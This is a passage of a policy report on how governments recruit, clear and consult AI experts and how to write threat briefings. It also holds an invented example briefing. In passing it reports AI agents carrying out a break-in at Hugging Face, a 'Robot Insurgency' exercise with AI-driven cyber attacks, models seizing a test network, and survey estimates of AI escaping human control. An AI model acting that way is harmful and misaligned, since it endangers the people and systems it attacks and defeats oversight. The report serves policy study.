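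Borrowing is a poor way to get people who know both AI and another field, such as biology or hacking. LawAI's interviewees said such people are exceedingly rare, and specialists in a single field need them as translators. Developing a shared technical language usually takes longer than a crisis lasts, so an agency that finds such a person should try hard to keep them. Agencies also need permanent managers, because federal rules don't let contractors make core government decisions.

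### Budgets, departures and pay

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts this at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million by including half of a two-year loan, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million. Transformer also says UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. CAISI had slightly over 20 in 2025, by LawAI's count.

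A bill in Congress would give the American centre $20 million a year, although its sponsor thinks the work needs closer to $100 million. Paying a hundred specialists $195,000 each, about the most that the government's new Tech Force programme expects to pay, would use $19.5 million of the $20 million and leave almost nothing for computing.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the centre. If the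 centre still had about 20 staff, it would lose roughly one in seven of them. The move might give the three officials more influence, but it would leave their colleagues with less help on testing.

Other offices have lost people too. Horizon reported in June that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. That figure covers all staff, so it doesn't show how much AI expertise the agency lost. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, hired roughly 50 people for an "AI Corps" in 2024, and LawAI says a number of them have since left.

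Pay is an obvious reason governments struggle to hire AI experts. Top researchers at frontier companies can earn seven or even eight figures a year, while federal pay stops at six. Someone earning $2 million would take a cut of about 90% to accept $195,000. But few people earn that much, and universities and nonprofits pay far less than the companies do. Low pay also doesn't keep everyone away. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

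### Waiting for a clearance

LawAI estimates that a secret-level clearance takes several months. A top secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence takes at least six months, and often a year or more. Even the faster hiring routes take three to six months. If an agency had decided to clear an outside engineer on July 20, 2026, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, she would have received her top secret clearance in late January 2027 at the earliest.

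Agencies can grant an interim clearance after an initial review, which may save several months. One of LawAI's interviewees said the Defense Department had recently cut the wait for an interim clearance to days or weeks. But some agencies restrict interim clearances so heavily that holders can do little useful work. People who already have a clearance may wait weeks or months for a second agency to accept it.

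The rules also exclude many candidates. Illegal drug use in the year before applying often disqualifies a person, even if the drug was marijuana and their state allows it. Most AI specialists with doctorates in the United States were born abroad, and those who aren't citizens can't get a clearance, although agencies can sometimes grant them limited access. An agency can still employ people without clearance for unclassified testing, which is the only kind CAISI leads.

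A first top secret clearance costs the agency a little over $5,000, far less than a specialist's salary. Clearing people before a crisis is therefore worth the money, even if the agency never calls most of them.

### The ways in

| Route | How a person enters | Time | Access | Results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special hiring and pay powers | An agency appoints them under streamlined rules | 3–6 months, plus any clearance | Depends on the job | NSPM-11 sets no target |
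| US Tech Force | They apply centrally, then an agency interviews them | 30–45 days to first offers (planned) | Depends on the agency | Target of 1,000; number in post unclear |
| Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship | Horizon places them in a federal office | "Accelerated" | Depends on the office | Launched in June; number placed unclear |
| Secondment | Their employer lends them | 3–6 months by the main route | Depends on the task | Possibly Anthropic engineers at the NSA |
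| Strategic Reserve | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | No clear public sign of members |

NSPM-11 tells agencies to use special hiring and pay powers but doesn't create new ones. Each of the powers LawAI considers most promising has a drawback. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or nonprofit can lend an agency an employee and share the cost, but a for-profit company can't. An agency can appoint a company's engineer as an expert or consultant, but not to do work its regular staff already do. Schedule A appointments allow a wider range of work but no cost-sharing.

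The Tech Force has the largest hiring target of these programmes. *US government launches 'Tech Force' to hire AI talent* (Duffy, 2025) describes a plan to hire 1,000 early-career technologists for two years at about $130,000–195,000. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, hoped to have most of them in post by the end of March 2026. After applications started arriving, its director, Scott Kupor, said he expected the first offers within 30–45 days, according to Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government*.

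Most of the planned work involves using AI, such as putting it into drones and building a savings-account platform at the tax agency. HSToday's *Federal Government Establishes Tech Force to Support AI and Technology Modernization* lists the departments of War, Homeland Security and Energy among the participants, so some recruits may end up near threat work. Executive Order 14409 also directs OPM to hire more cybersecurity staff through the programme. But early-career engineers will probably need to work with experienced colleagues before they can find the mistakes in a company's evaluation.

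Horizon's fellowship is for more experienced people. The Federation of American Scientists' AI safety fellowship attracted more than 3,700 applicants, according to *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Its fellows develop policy proposals at the Federation, so they advise from outside government and get no official access through the fellowship. The number of applicants suggests plenty of interest in AI policy, but it doesn't show how many applicants could test a model.

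The Defense Department has had its own programme for staff exchanges with companies since Congress approved one in the defence act for 2017. Small Wars Journal (2026) mentions in passing that Anthropic engineers with security clearances were already embedded at the NSA to help evaluate and protect frontier models, but this is a single source and needs confirmation. If the report is right, the NSA was learning directly from Anthropic's engineers in the same month that the administration forced the company to withdraw Mythos.

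### A reserve that can be called up

The AI National Security Strategic Reserve is meant to avoid most of these delays by finding outside experts before anyone needs them. NSPM-11 gave OPM until October 3, 2026, to "initiate efforts to establish" it, and holding a planning meeting would probably have been enough to meet that requirement. Small Wars Journal calls the idea "novel and untested" and expects problems with clearances, intellectual property and pay. Kupor is responsible for the reserve on top of plenty of other work. He is also a vice chair of Trump's AI task force, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

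LawAI had already proposed a similar reserve in more detail. Its reservists would get their clearances in advance, keep their ordinary jobs and train together. In a crisis, the government could call them up as "special government employees", a status for people who serve no more than 130 days in a year. Their pay and job protection would be similar to those of military reservists. The Federal Emergency Management Agency similarly signs contracts for goods and services before a disaster.

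A reserve looks like the best answer to slow clearances, but an AI company may refuse to release its engineers just when the government needs them. After the Hugging Face attack, the people who knew the agents best presumably had urgent work at OpenAI. The reserve would therefore need several people with each skill, from different employers.

### What UK AISI can offer a researcher

The American centre seems to have good people, and Transformer says that many regard its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. UK AISI has more of them and can offer researchers from frontier companies more than a salary. It has money for experiments, tests unreleased models with their filters off, and publishes its findings. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The interim director appointed in September 2025 had been a chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's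 signals intelligence agency.

Researchers can also see their work having an effect. The reports OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The companies choose what to list, so the difference isn't a fair measure of the two teams' skill, but someone deciding where to work might still notice it. It's unclear how much any of this matters to recruits compared with pay.

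Congress could match the British budget, and the White House could let the centre publish again. Keeping a director in post for more than a few months would cost nothing. A law giving the centre a permanent role might reassure candidates who worry that the next administration will abolish it. Leung's double role would be harder to reproduce because many American departments and White House offices share responsibility for AI.

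### Training the people already there

Most officials who handle AI threats will never be AI specialists. NSPM-11 gave the DNI and the Secretary of War until October 3 to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum". The curriculum has to teach staff to use AI tools within the rules and to understand what the latest models can do, where they fail and what this means for national security.

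The rules for using AI tools probably change slowly enough to teach in an annual course, but what the latest models can do changes too quickly. For example, a November course teaching that no model had solved UK AISI's hardest simulated network would have been out of date on December 1. Short monthly updates from people who test the models would be more useful than a longer course.

Government can train people in large numbers. The Federation of American Scientists credits Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute with helping to train more than 160,000 defence contracting staff as part of a cybersecurity certification scheme. But we can't tell from that figure whether they made better decisions afterwards.

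AI companies can also help with training. About 25 technology companies agreed to provide mentoring and career advice to Tech Force members, who can also take part in technical training. A company's engineers know its models better than anyone, but they have a reason to emphasize the models' strengths, especially when the people they teach may later choose suppliers. Agencies could ask the engineers for demonstrations and have independent testers teach the models' limits.

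NSPM-11 doesn't require anyone to check whether the curriculum improves judgement, although a check would be fairly easy. An agency could show officials a few claims, such as that a model scored 95% on a biology test or that a chatbot refused to explain an attack, and record the questions they ask. Good questions would include which version of the model was tested, who would use it and what those users could do without it. If officials asked better questions six months after the course than colleagues still waiting to take it, the course would probably be working.

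### Staff who come from the companies and go back

Many engineers on loan from AI companies hold shares or stock options, so they may have to judge a model whose success would make them richer. LawAI expects few of them to sell their holdings for a few weeks in government, and restrictions on their later work could last much longer than the government job. Agencies can bring in contractors' employees more quickly because the personal conflict-of-interest rules generally don't apply to them, but this doesn't remove the conflict.

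A job that someone hopes to get can also create a conflict of interest. The Tech Force ends with a job fair that includes private employers, and Fox Business reports that many members are expected to move to companies. Senior officials also move to companies. Reuters' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026) describes Driscoll's new post advising the company's leaders on national security. The move is not improper, and he may help OpenAI understand what agencies need. But an official who expects such an offer has a reason not to annoy the company.

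The usual reply to concerns about conflicts of interest is that the government has nobody else to ask. LawAI finds that the overwhelming majority of AI technical expertise is outside the federal government and that companies have the highest concentration of it. It also argues that people called up in a crisis mostly solve technical problems for a short time, which limits their chances to favour an employer.

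The reply is only partly right. Universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND also have specialists, and the research centres' staff often have clearances already. AI companies are hardest to replace when the work requires recent experience with unreleased frontier models. Technical work isn't always neutral, either, since a finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold could delay a product worth billions of dollars.

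LawAI suggests "ethical walls" that keep borrowed staff away from certain information and decisions. These are harder to build than they sound because conflicts of interest extend to rival companies. An OpenAI engineer shouldn't assess OpenAI's models, but she also stands to gain if Anthropic's do badly. If the agency keeps her away from both, she can still design tests and train permanent staff to run them. If it must use her on a rival's model, someone without a stake in either company should repeat the important tests, and a permanent official should sign the finding.

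## The channels through which outside experts reach officials

Most people who understand frontier models will never work for a government, even on loan, so officials hear from them through meetings, reports, tests and exercises. The channel affects what an expert can say and whether anyone can check it later. A virologist at a public hearing can't describe the step at which most weapons programmes fail. She might describe it in a closed meeting with people who hold security clearances, but then no outside colleague could correct her mistakes.

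| Channel | Who speaks | Who hears | What they can say | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | Witnesses the committee picks | Legislators, press, public | Nothing secret | A transcript, occasionally a bill |
| Closed briefing | Invited experts or companies | Legislators or their staff | Whatever the listeners may know | Often nothing public |
| Standing advisory body | Appointed members | A president, minister or agency | Depends on clearances | Advice that officials can ignore |
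| Commissioned report | A chosen group | Whoever asked for it | Often a public and a secret version | A written answer months later |
| Joint testing | Technical staff | Government testers | Details of unreleased models | A finding, sometimes a fix |
| Tabletop exercise | Players and organisers | The officials taking part | Depends on the players | A list of weak points |
| Open letter | Anyone | Everyone | Nothing secret | Press coverage |

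### Hearings and briefings

In Congress, the majority party runs the committees and picks most of the witnesses. Witnesses testify on the record, and lying to a committee is a crime, so anyone can hold an expert to her testimony years later. But committees don't have to invite outside experts. In January 2026, a House subcommittee held a hearing on President Trump's AI strategy. The hearing's charter, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), lists one witness, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who co-wrote the strategy. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that Democrats are set to take control of both chambers in January 2027, which will probably change the witness lists.

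At the best-known closed briefing of 2026, on September 16, Senator Bernie Sanders invited members of Congress to hear Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that today's AI builds on. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists two other announced speakers: Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set up safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl".

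Sanders had invited both parties, but almost everyone who came was a Democrat. The only Republican was John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). A week earlier, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) had reported that the subject would be AI's "extraordinary dangers". That subject may have put off members who weren't already worried.

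HuffPost Greece's *Ο «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) points out that a briefing leaves no transcript or sworn testimony, so the public knows only what participants chose to tell reporters. After the Capitol briefing it describes, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that only a few minutes were left to gain meaningful control of agents that had begun to copy themselves. That seems to go beyond the published evidence, which shows agents working together but not copying themselves. Without a transcript, the public can't tell whether Warren misunderstood a speaker, a speaker exaggerated, or someone in the room knew more than has been published.

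The briefing seems to have changed little. SBS reports that the Hugging Face attack had already restarted talks in Congress about older AI proposals. The attack had also prompted a bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would require developers of powerful models to keep the technical ability to shut those models down, and create a process for the government to order a shutdown. Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track a separate "kill switch" bill, but Senator Rand Paul refused the unanimous consent it needed. Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI putting humanity in danger deserved serious attention, and that Congress wasn't ready to give it that attention.

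Companies give briefings too. In spring 2026, some briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on models with strong cyber abilities. Such meetings get less attention than Hinton's but may matter more, because committee staff draft bills and have time for technical questions. But a company decides what to show them, and few staff can repeat its tests.

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has briefed members of both houses of Parliament one at a time. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had added their names to its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, though this doesn't commit them to vote for such rules. ControlAI got a better response than Sanders did from Republicans, perhaps because a private conversation is less risky for a politician than attending another party's event.

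Joint testing gives officials stronger evidence than an expert's opinion because they can see the results themselves. However, the people who meet are usually engineers, so someone then has to explain the findings to a minister or senator. This need for explanation made Cotra useful to Sanders, since she could answer factual questions about the Hugging Face attack as well as offer a forecast.

### The Super Intelligence Force

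President Trump didn't seem to share Hinton's concern. In mid-September he told a technology conference in Los Angeles that fears about AI were "all a hoax". He was speaking by phone after Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, put him on speaker, according to IBTimes UK. Few academics have this kind of informal access to a president.

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Jay Clayton leads alongside his job as Director of National Intelligence. Because the White House didn't release full details, much of what outsiders know about it comes from newspapers that obtained the charter.

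Nearly all the task force's members are senior officials. Clayton's three vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Defense Department, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* also lists the vice president, the defence secretary and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds the Treasury secretary. The charter names two outside participants, the venture capitalist David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Both know how the White House works, but neither is an AI researcher.

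The force has 120 days to send Trump and Wiles a report. According to the Hindustan Times, the report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The charter also directs the group towards sectors such as banking, energy, transport, farming and water. It allows an extension or a transfer of the work to a permanent agency.

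Officials told *The Wall Street Journal* that the force would treat industry as the main manager of AI risk, so part of its answer was settled before its study began. Under its charter, the force is to identify ways to strengthen the federal response using existing powers. UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force* reports that the group will also recommend changes to the law. Congress would have to pass any new law, but several influential Republican senators reportedly learned of the force only when Trump announced it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

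Outside experts can reach officials through the force's consultations. Trump promised that the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Universities aren't on that list, but Clayton is free to consult them too.

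At its first meeting, on October 15, the task force set up three committees. Michael's committee covers reporting and response, Kupor's covers critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's covers law enforcement and responsibility, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a separate group on the companies' voluntary accord, and the Department of Labor is to receive reports on jobs and the economy. An expert with evidence about biological weapons may not be able to tell from these assignments which committee to contact.

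The Justice Department has since created its own task force to coordinate AI prosecutions and lawsuits. It is also the department's main contact with Clayton's group, as MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* reports. Clayton says the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Company engineers who want to warn the force about a problem may therefore want a lawyer with them, which tends to make conversations less candid.

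By mid-November, the publicly visible results were mostly committees and plans. The force announced no new rules after its November 12 meeting.

### The science council's risk study

The task force made its most important request for outside advice to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of unpaid experts from outside the federal government. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that PCAST is to evaluate risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other "dual-use" applications (with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". These areas match the main threats quite well, and the third could cover loss of control, which US testing has mostly omitted.

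It is less clear whether the council can do the work. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) lists the first 13 members, almost all of them current or former heads of technology companies.

| | First Trump administration | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 15 | 13 |
| University scientists | 8 | 1 |
| Others | 2 chief executives, 5 heads of research or technology | Mostly current or former chief executives |

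The university scientist is John Martinis, a physicist. Seven of the others, including Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, have led companies that build AI models or sell the chips and computers that run them. They know a lot about what AI companies can afford and how quickly they can build, but a study of accountability requires them to judge rules that would apply to their own firms. None of the 13 holds a post in biosecurity.

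Sacks has an unusual number of roles. He takes part in the force, co-chairs the council with Kratsios, and will lead the risk study, so he is helping to set the study's question, answer it and receive the answer. In March he said the council's recommendations would ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. That is a fair aim for a technology council, but an awkward starting point for a study of risk.

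Still, company leaders can get facts from their own staff that no professor could, and presidents may pay more attention to people they already trust. The council can also add the expertise it lacks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) allows up to 24 members, and in March the administration promised more appointments. A few specialists in biological weapons and AI evaluation would improve the study considerably. American law generally requires advisory committees with outside members to be fairly balanced and to meet openly, so the public may see more of the council's work than of the force's.

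On November 8, the Associated Press carried a White House statement that Trump had commissioned the report, which had no findings yet. The council has to finish the study by mid-February 2027 for the force to use it in its own report.

### The EU's scientific panel and the international report

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of outside experts who can start an inquiry themselves. Under the Commission's rules, the panel can have up to 60 members. They must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI developers, and the independence requirement would exclude several members of Trump's council.

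Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's strictest category, models with "systemic risk". The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission can then use its powers to demand documents and evaluate the model.

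The panel can alert the Commission without being asked, and a written alert makes it harder for officials to claim later that nobody told them. But the Commission may still do nothing. The experts also need evidence, and companies hold most of it. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf, but this helps only when the panel's members already know roughly what to look for. An internal model, such as the research model in the Hugging Face attack, would be a particularly hard case, because the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market.

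The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. More than 100 experts contribute to it, and the governments' nominees comment on drafts, but the writers control the text. The report summarises the evidence and has no power to trigger any action. It deliberately makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same facts. A small country can use the report without employing any AI researchers.

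The report's main weakness as a threat briefing is that it goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition came out in February, two months before UK AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview. Two shorter updates came out in late 2025 to reduce this problem. The report also relies on public evidence, so an intelligence agency can't learn much from it about unreleased models or particular hostile groups. It is a good introduction for new officials, but it is a poor basis for urgent decisions.

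### Tabletop exercises

Officials can also learn by rehearsing a crisis. In June 2024, CISA held a four-hour exercise on a security incident involving an AI system, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. After a second exercise that autumn, it published a playbook in January 2025 on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about such incidents. Exercises help reveal practical gaps in information sharing, and even a short one could have prevented OpenAI's misdirected email about the Medicare breach.

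RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, has run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", about crises involving AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, players took the roles of the president's senior national security advisers during a wave of AI-driven cyber attacks. At first they couldn't tell who or what was responsible, and their preferred response depended heavily on the answer. That makes sense, because a threat of retaliation that might stop a government won't stop a program. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July 2026.

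Intelligence Rising is a longer game in which teams run governments and AI companies over several imagined years. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games played over four years. They found that races between teams were destabilising, that teams often made international agreements but struggled to keep them robust, and that the security of AI developers' systems mattered a great deal.

An exercise can't show how likely its scenario is, because every group of players will meet a rogue AI if the organisers write one into the script. The 43 games also shared a set of rules, so a pattern that appears in most of them may come from those rules rather than from how governments behave. Players know that nobody will die and that no voter will blame them, which probably makes some of them bolder than they would be in office. If players lacked information, it may only be because the organisers withheld it.

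An exercise's results are most convincing when they concern the participants' own arrangements. If three agencies each believe that another will call the company, they have a coordination problem, even if the scenario that exposed it is far-fetched. An agency could repeat the exercise a year later to see whether it has fixed the problem.

### JASON and the Office of Technology Assessment

JASON, an American advisory group that began in 1960, suggests what helps a channel for outside advice to survive. Its members are a few dozen academic scientists, most with security clearances, who spend several weeks each summer on technical problems for the government. They have university jobs, so they don't depend on the Pentagon for a living, and they choose their own new members.

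That independence has lost them sponsors. In 2002, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA stopped paying for JASON after the group refused to admit candidates DARPA had proposed, and another Pentagon office took over the funding. In 2019, the Pentagon decided to end its main contract with JASON, and the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons agreed to fund the group instead. JASON has survived largely because several agencies wanted its help, so another could pay when one stopped.

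Independence and access to classified information don't guarantee foresight, however. In a 2017 study of AI for the Pentagon, JASON reported that most computer scientists considered talk of existential threats from AI uninformed at best. This may have been an accurate account of opinion at the time, but an official still relying on it in 2026 would have been poorly prepared.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress from the 1970s until 1995 and produced about 750 studies. Its governing board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, a sensible protection against bias. But all its money came from Congress, and after Republicans won both chambers in 1994, they stopped funding the office to save money in Congress's own budget. It had cost roughly $20 million a year, about twice what CAISI gets now, before adjusting for inflation. Critics also complained that its studies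 took too long and that Congress could get similar advice elsewhere. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could bring the office back by funding it again.

A legal basis therefore protects an expert body less than it seems to, and relying on a single sponsor is risky. The Super Intelligence Force depends on one president and has no law of its own. The EU's scientific panel is more secure because closing it would require changing the AI Act, although the Commission could still neglect it. Britain's smaller version of the OTA, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, dates from 1989 and still exists, perhaps partly because its short briefing notes cost little to produce and are quick to read.

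### Who has no channel

Academics without clearances can speak at hearings and contribute to the international report, but they can't see the classified evidence or, in most cases, the unreleased models. A cleared official may discount an academic's objection because the academic hasn't seen the secret material, even when the objection is to a basic error in method. JASON shows that governments can clear academics who keep their university posts, but it has never had room for more than a few dozen.

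Industry critics' access to officials depends on who sends the invitations. Protect Democracy, for example, had to sue to try to see the government's testing framework. Critics who think the companies understate the danger have allies such as Sanders, but those who think both the companies and their opponents exaggerate what AI can do are in a worse position. Neither the speakers announced for the September briefing nor the science council's first members included a prominent sceptic of that kind, so officials who attend only such meetings may never hear the best argument against a claimed threat.

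Any of these people can publish an open letter at no cost. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published one that asked laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. A letter can still make its organisers well known. Tegmark, who led that campaign, was on Sanders's list of speakers three years later.

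Smaller states mostly hear about frontier AI second-hand. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026, but only 15 countries have seats on it at any time. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, partly to give other countries a source of advice. The panel can explain the published evidence to them, but it can't make a company in California tell a Pacific government that an AI agent has broken into the country's health service.

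## Preparing a threat briefing and checking what it claims

Officials come to a briefing with opinions about AI, and a briefer who doesn't know what they are may spend half an hour proving something the official already believes. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on what American security specialists think. It reports a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology ran between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of the 350 people invited, 111 completed the survey, and 87% of those work or have worked for the US government.

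Misuse by adversaries was among the top three AI threats for 72% of respondents. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. But the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75% and clustered towards the two ends, so few respondents gave an estimate near the median. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050. Many respondents evidently think AI could escape human control without killing millions, so a briefer who warns this audience about "loss of control" has to specify how severe an outcome she means.

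These figures don't describe officials in general. More than 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the Institute found them through professional networks and other participants' suggestions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who consider AI important may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, funded the survey. The survey closed the day before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, so it can't show whether the incident changed anyone's mind.

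Legislators seem to know less. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov poll of British MPs, found that 44% were optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood its implications. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is more recent but less rigorous. She briefed British parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI until May 2025, and estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. One parliamentarian assured the group that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. A staffer thought ChatGPT was useful only for mediocre chicken recipes. These two people need different briefings, and a briefer could ask a couple of questions beforehand to learn which one to prepare.

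### From the decision to the options

The briefer should first find out what the official has to decide and by when. If the official has nothing to decide, a short note is usually enough.

The briefing next states its claim in one sentence, including who might do what, by when and with what probability. Rescorla opens each paragraph of his summary for policymakers with a flat claim, for example that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical. He then gives the reasons and a consequence, in this case that policy has to deal with the effects of misuse. Someone who reads only the first sentences still gets the argument. However, the claims have no probabilities, so this format suits an introduction to the subject better than a warning.

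A briefing should describe the steps from the actor to the harm in a few sentences and clearly mark the step where AI helps most. The full threat model can go in an annex.

For each piece of evidence, the official needs the date of the test or event, which may be months before the report. The briefer should also include the best evidence against the claim. Otherwise, the official will first hear it from someone who opposes the whole proposal.

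The briefer should state their confidence in a separate sentence and give the reason for it. They should then name something more specific than "further research" that would change the judgement and that people could observe before the official has to revisit the matter.

The options should include doing nothing, and the briefer should give the drawbacks of each option and its likely effect on the threat. Sometimes one option is best whether the threat is large or small, and the briefer should say so, because the official can then decide without settling the experts' disagreement about the threat's size.

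### A one-page example

The ministry, the hospitals and all the estimates in this example are invented. The UK AISI result is real.

> To the health minister, December 14, 2026
>
> **Decision.** You are deciding whether to pay for a team to repair flaws in hospital computer systems. The budget closes on January 20.
>
> **Claim.** In 2027, criminals are likely to force at least one of our 60 public hospitals to turn away ambulances for a day or more. We put the chance at 63%, with a range of 45–80%. Without AI, we would put it at 33%.
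>
> **How it would happen.** A gang steals a hospital employee's password, uses an AI agent to find unrepaired flaws and move through the network, then locks the patient records. AI helps most with moving through the network, where most gangs now fail. Good backups or alert security staff could still stop the attack.
>
> **Evidence.** Gangs have caused two such closures in the past five years. In our October survey, 22 hospitals took more than a month to install urgent repairs. On December 1, UK AISI reported that two AI models had taken over a well-protected test network, with the models' safeguards off and no security staff defending it. We know of no gang that has used a model this capable, which counts against our claim.
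>
> **Confidence.** Our confidence is low because we are using tests, not real attacks, to estimate how much AI will help gangs.
>
> **What would change our minds.** We would raise our estimate if an attack of this kind were confirmed at a hospital abroad. We would lower it if open models of similar ability had been available for six months without an increase in break-ins.
>
> **Options.** You could do nothing, spend 6 million on the 22 slowest hospitals, or spend 15 million on all 60. We think spending 6 million would cut the chance to about 50%, and spending 15 million would cut it to about 39%. Neither would help against flaws that nobody has found yet.

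The percentages come from a standard formula for rare events that happen independently of each other:

chance of at least one closure in a year = 1 − e^−(expected closures in a year)

Two closures in five years is 0.4 a year, which gives a 33% chance of at least one closure in a given year. The analysts assumed that AI would raise the rate to one a year, which gives 63%. If AI raised it to only 0.6, the chance would be 45%, and if AI raised it to 1.6, the chance would be 80%. The minister should therefore ask most of her questions about the assumed increase.

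A poor version of the same warning might read:

> Experts warn that advanced AI could soon enable devastating attacks on hospitals. AI recently solved the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours. Urgent action is needed to protect patients.

Nothing in the poor version is strictly false, but five hours was the fastest run, and the minister can't tell that the test network had no human defenders. She also can't tell who would attack, when, how likely an attack is, or what "urgent action" would cost. The poor version is easier to remember, though, and a minister with several briefings to read might well prefer it.

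### How officials take in expert advice

None of the studies below tested a briefing about AI. Most concern foreign policy, education or development programmes, so they are only a rough guide to how a minister would respond to a warning about AI.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports the most relevant experiment on wording. In it, 199 officials, mostly American military officers, read an invented plan to rescue hostages. Some read probabilities in words, such as "likely", and others read the equivalent percentages. Those who read percentages supported the rescue less, averaging 4.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.33 for those who read words. They also supported waiting for more information more strongly, averaging 4.11 compared with 3.14. Both differences are about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

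A second group of 208 officials read several scenarios. Numbers reduced their support by a similar amount in the same version of the hostage story, but the average effect across all the scenarios was only 0.10 points and not statistically significant. Numbers may make officials more cautious about some risky actions, and there is little sign that they make officials reckless, which critics of numerical estimates had feared. But the officials were judging the chance that an operation would succeed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a percentage would make a minister more or less willing to prepare for an attack.

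Officials are often too sure of their own estimates. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 58% of the time. The study measures accuracy with the Brier score, which for a single statement is:

(stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false

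A perfect score is zero, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and most would have done better by answering 50% every time.

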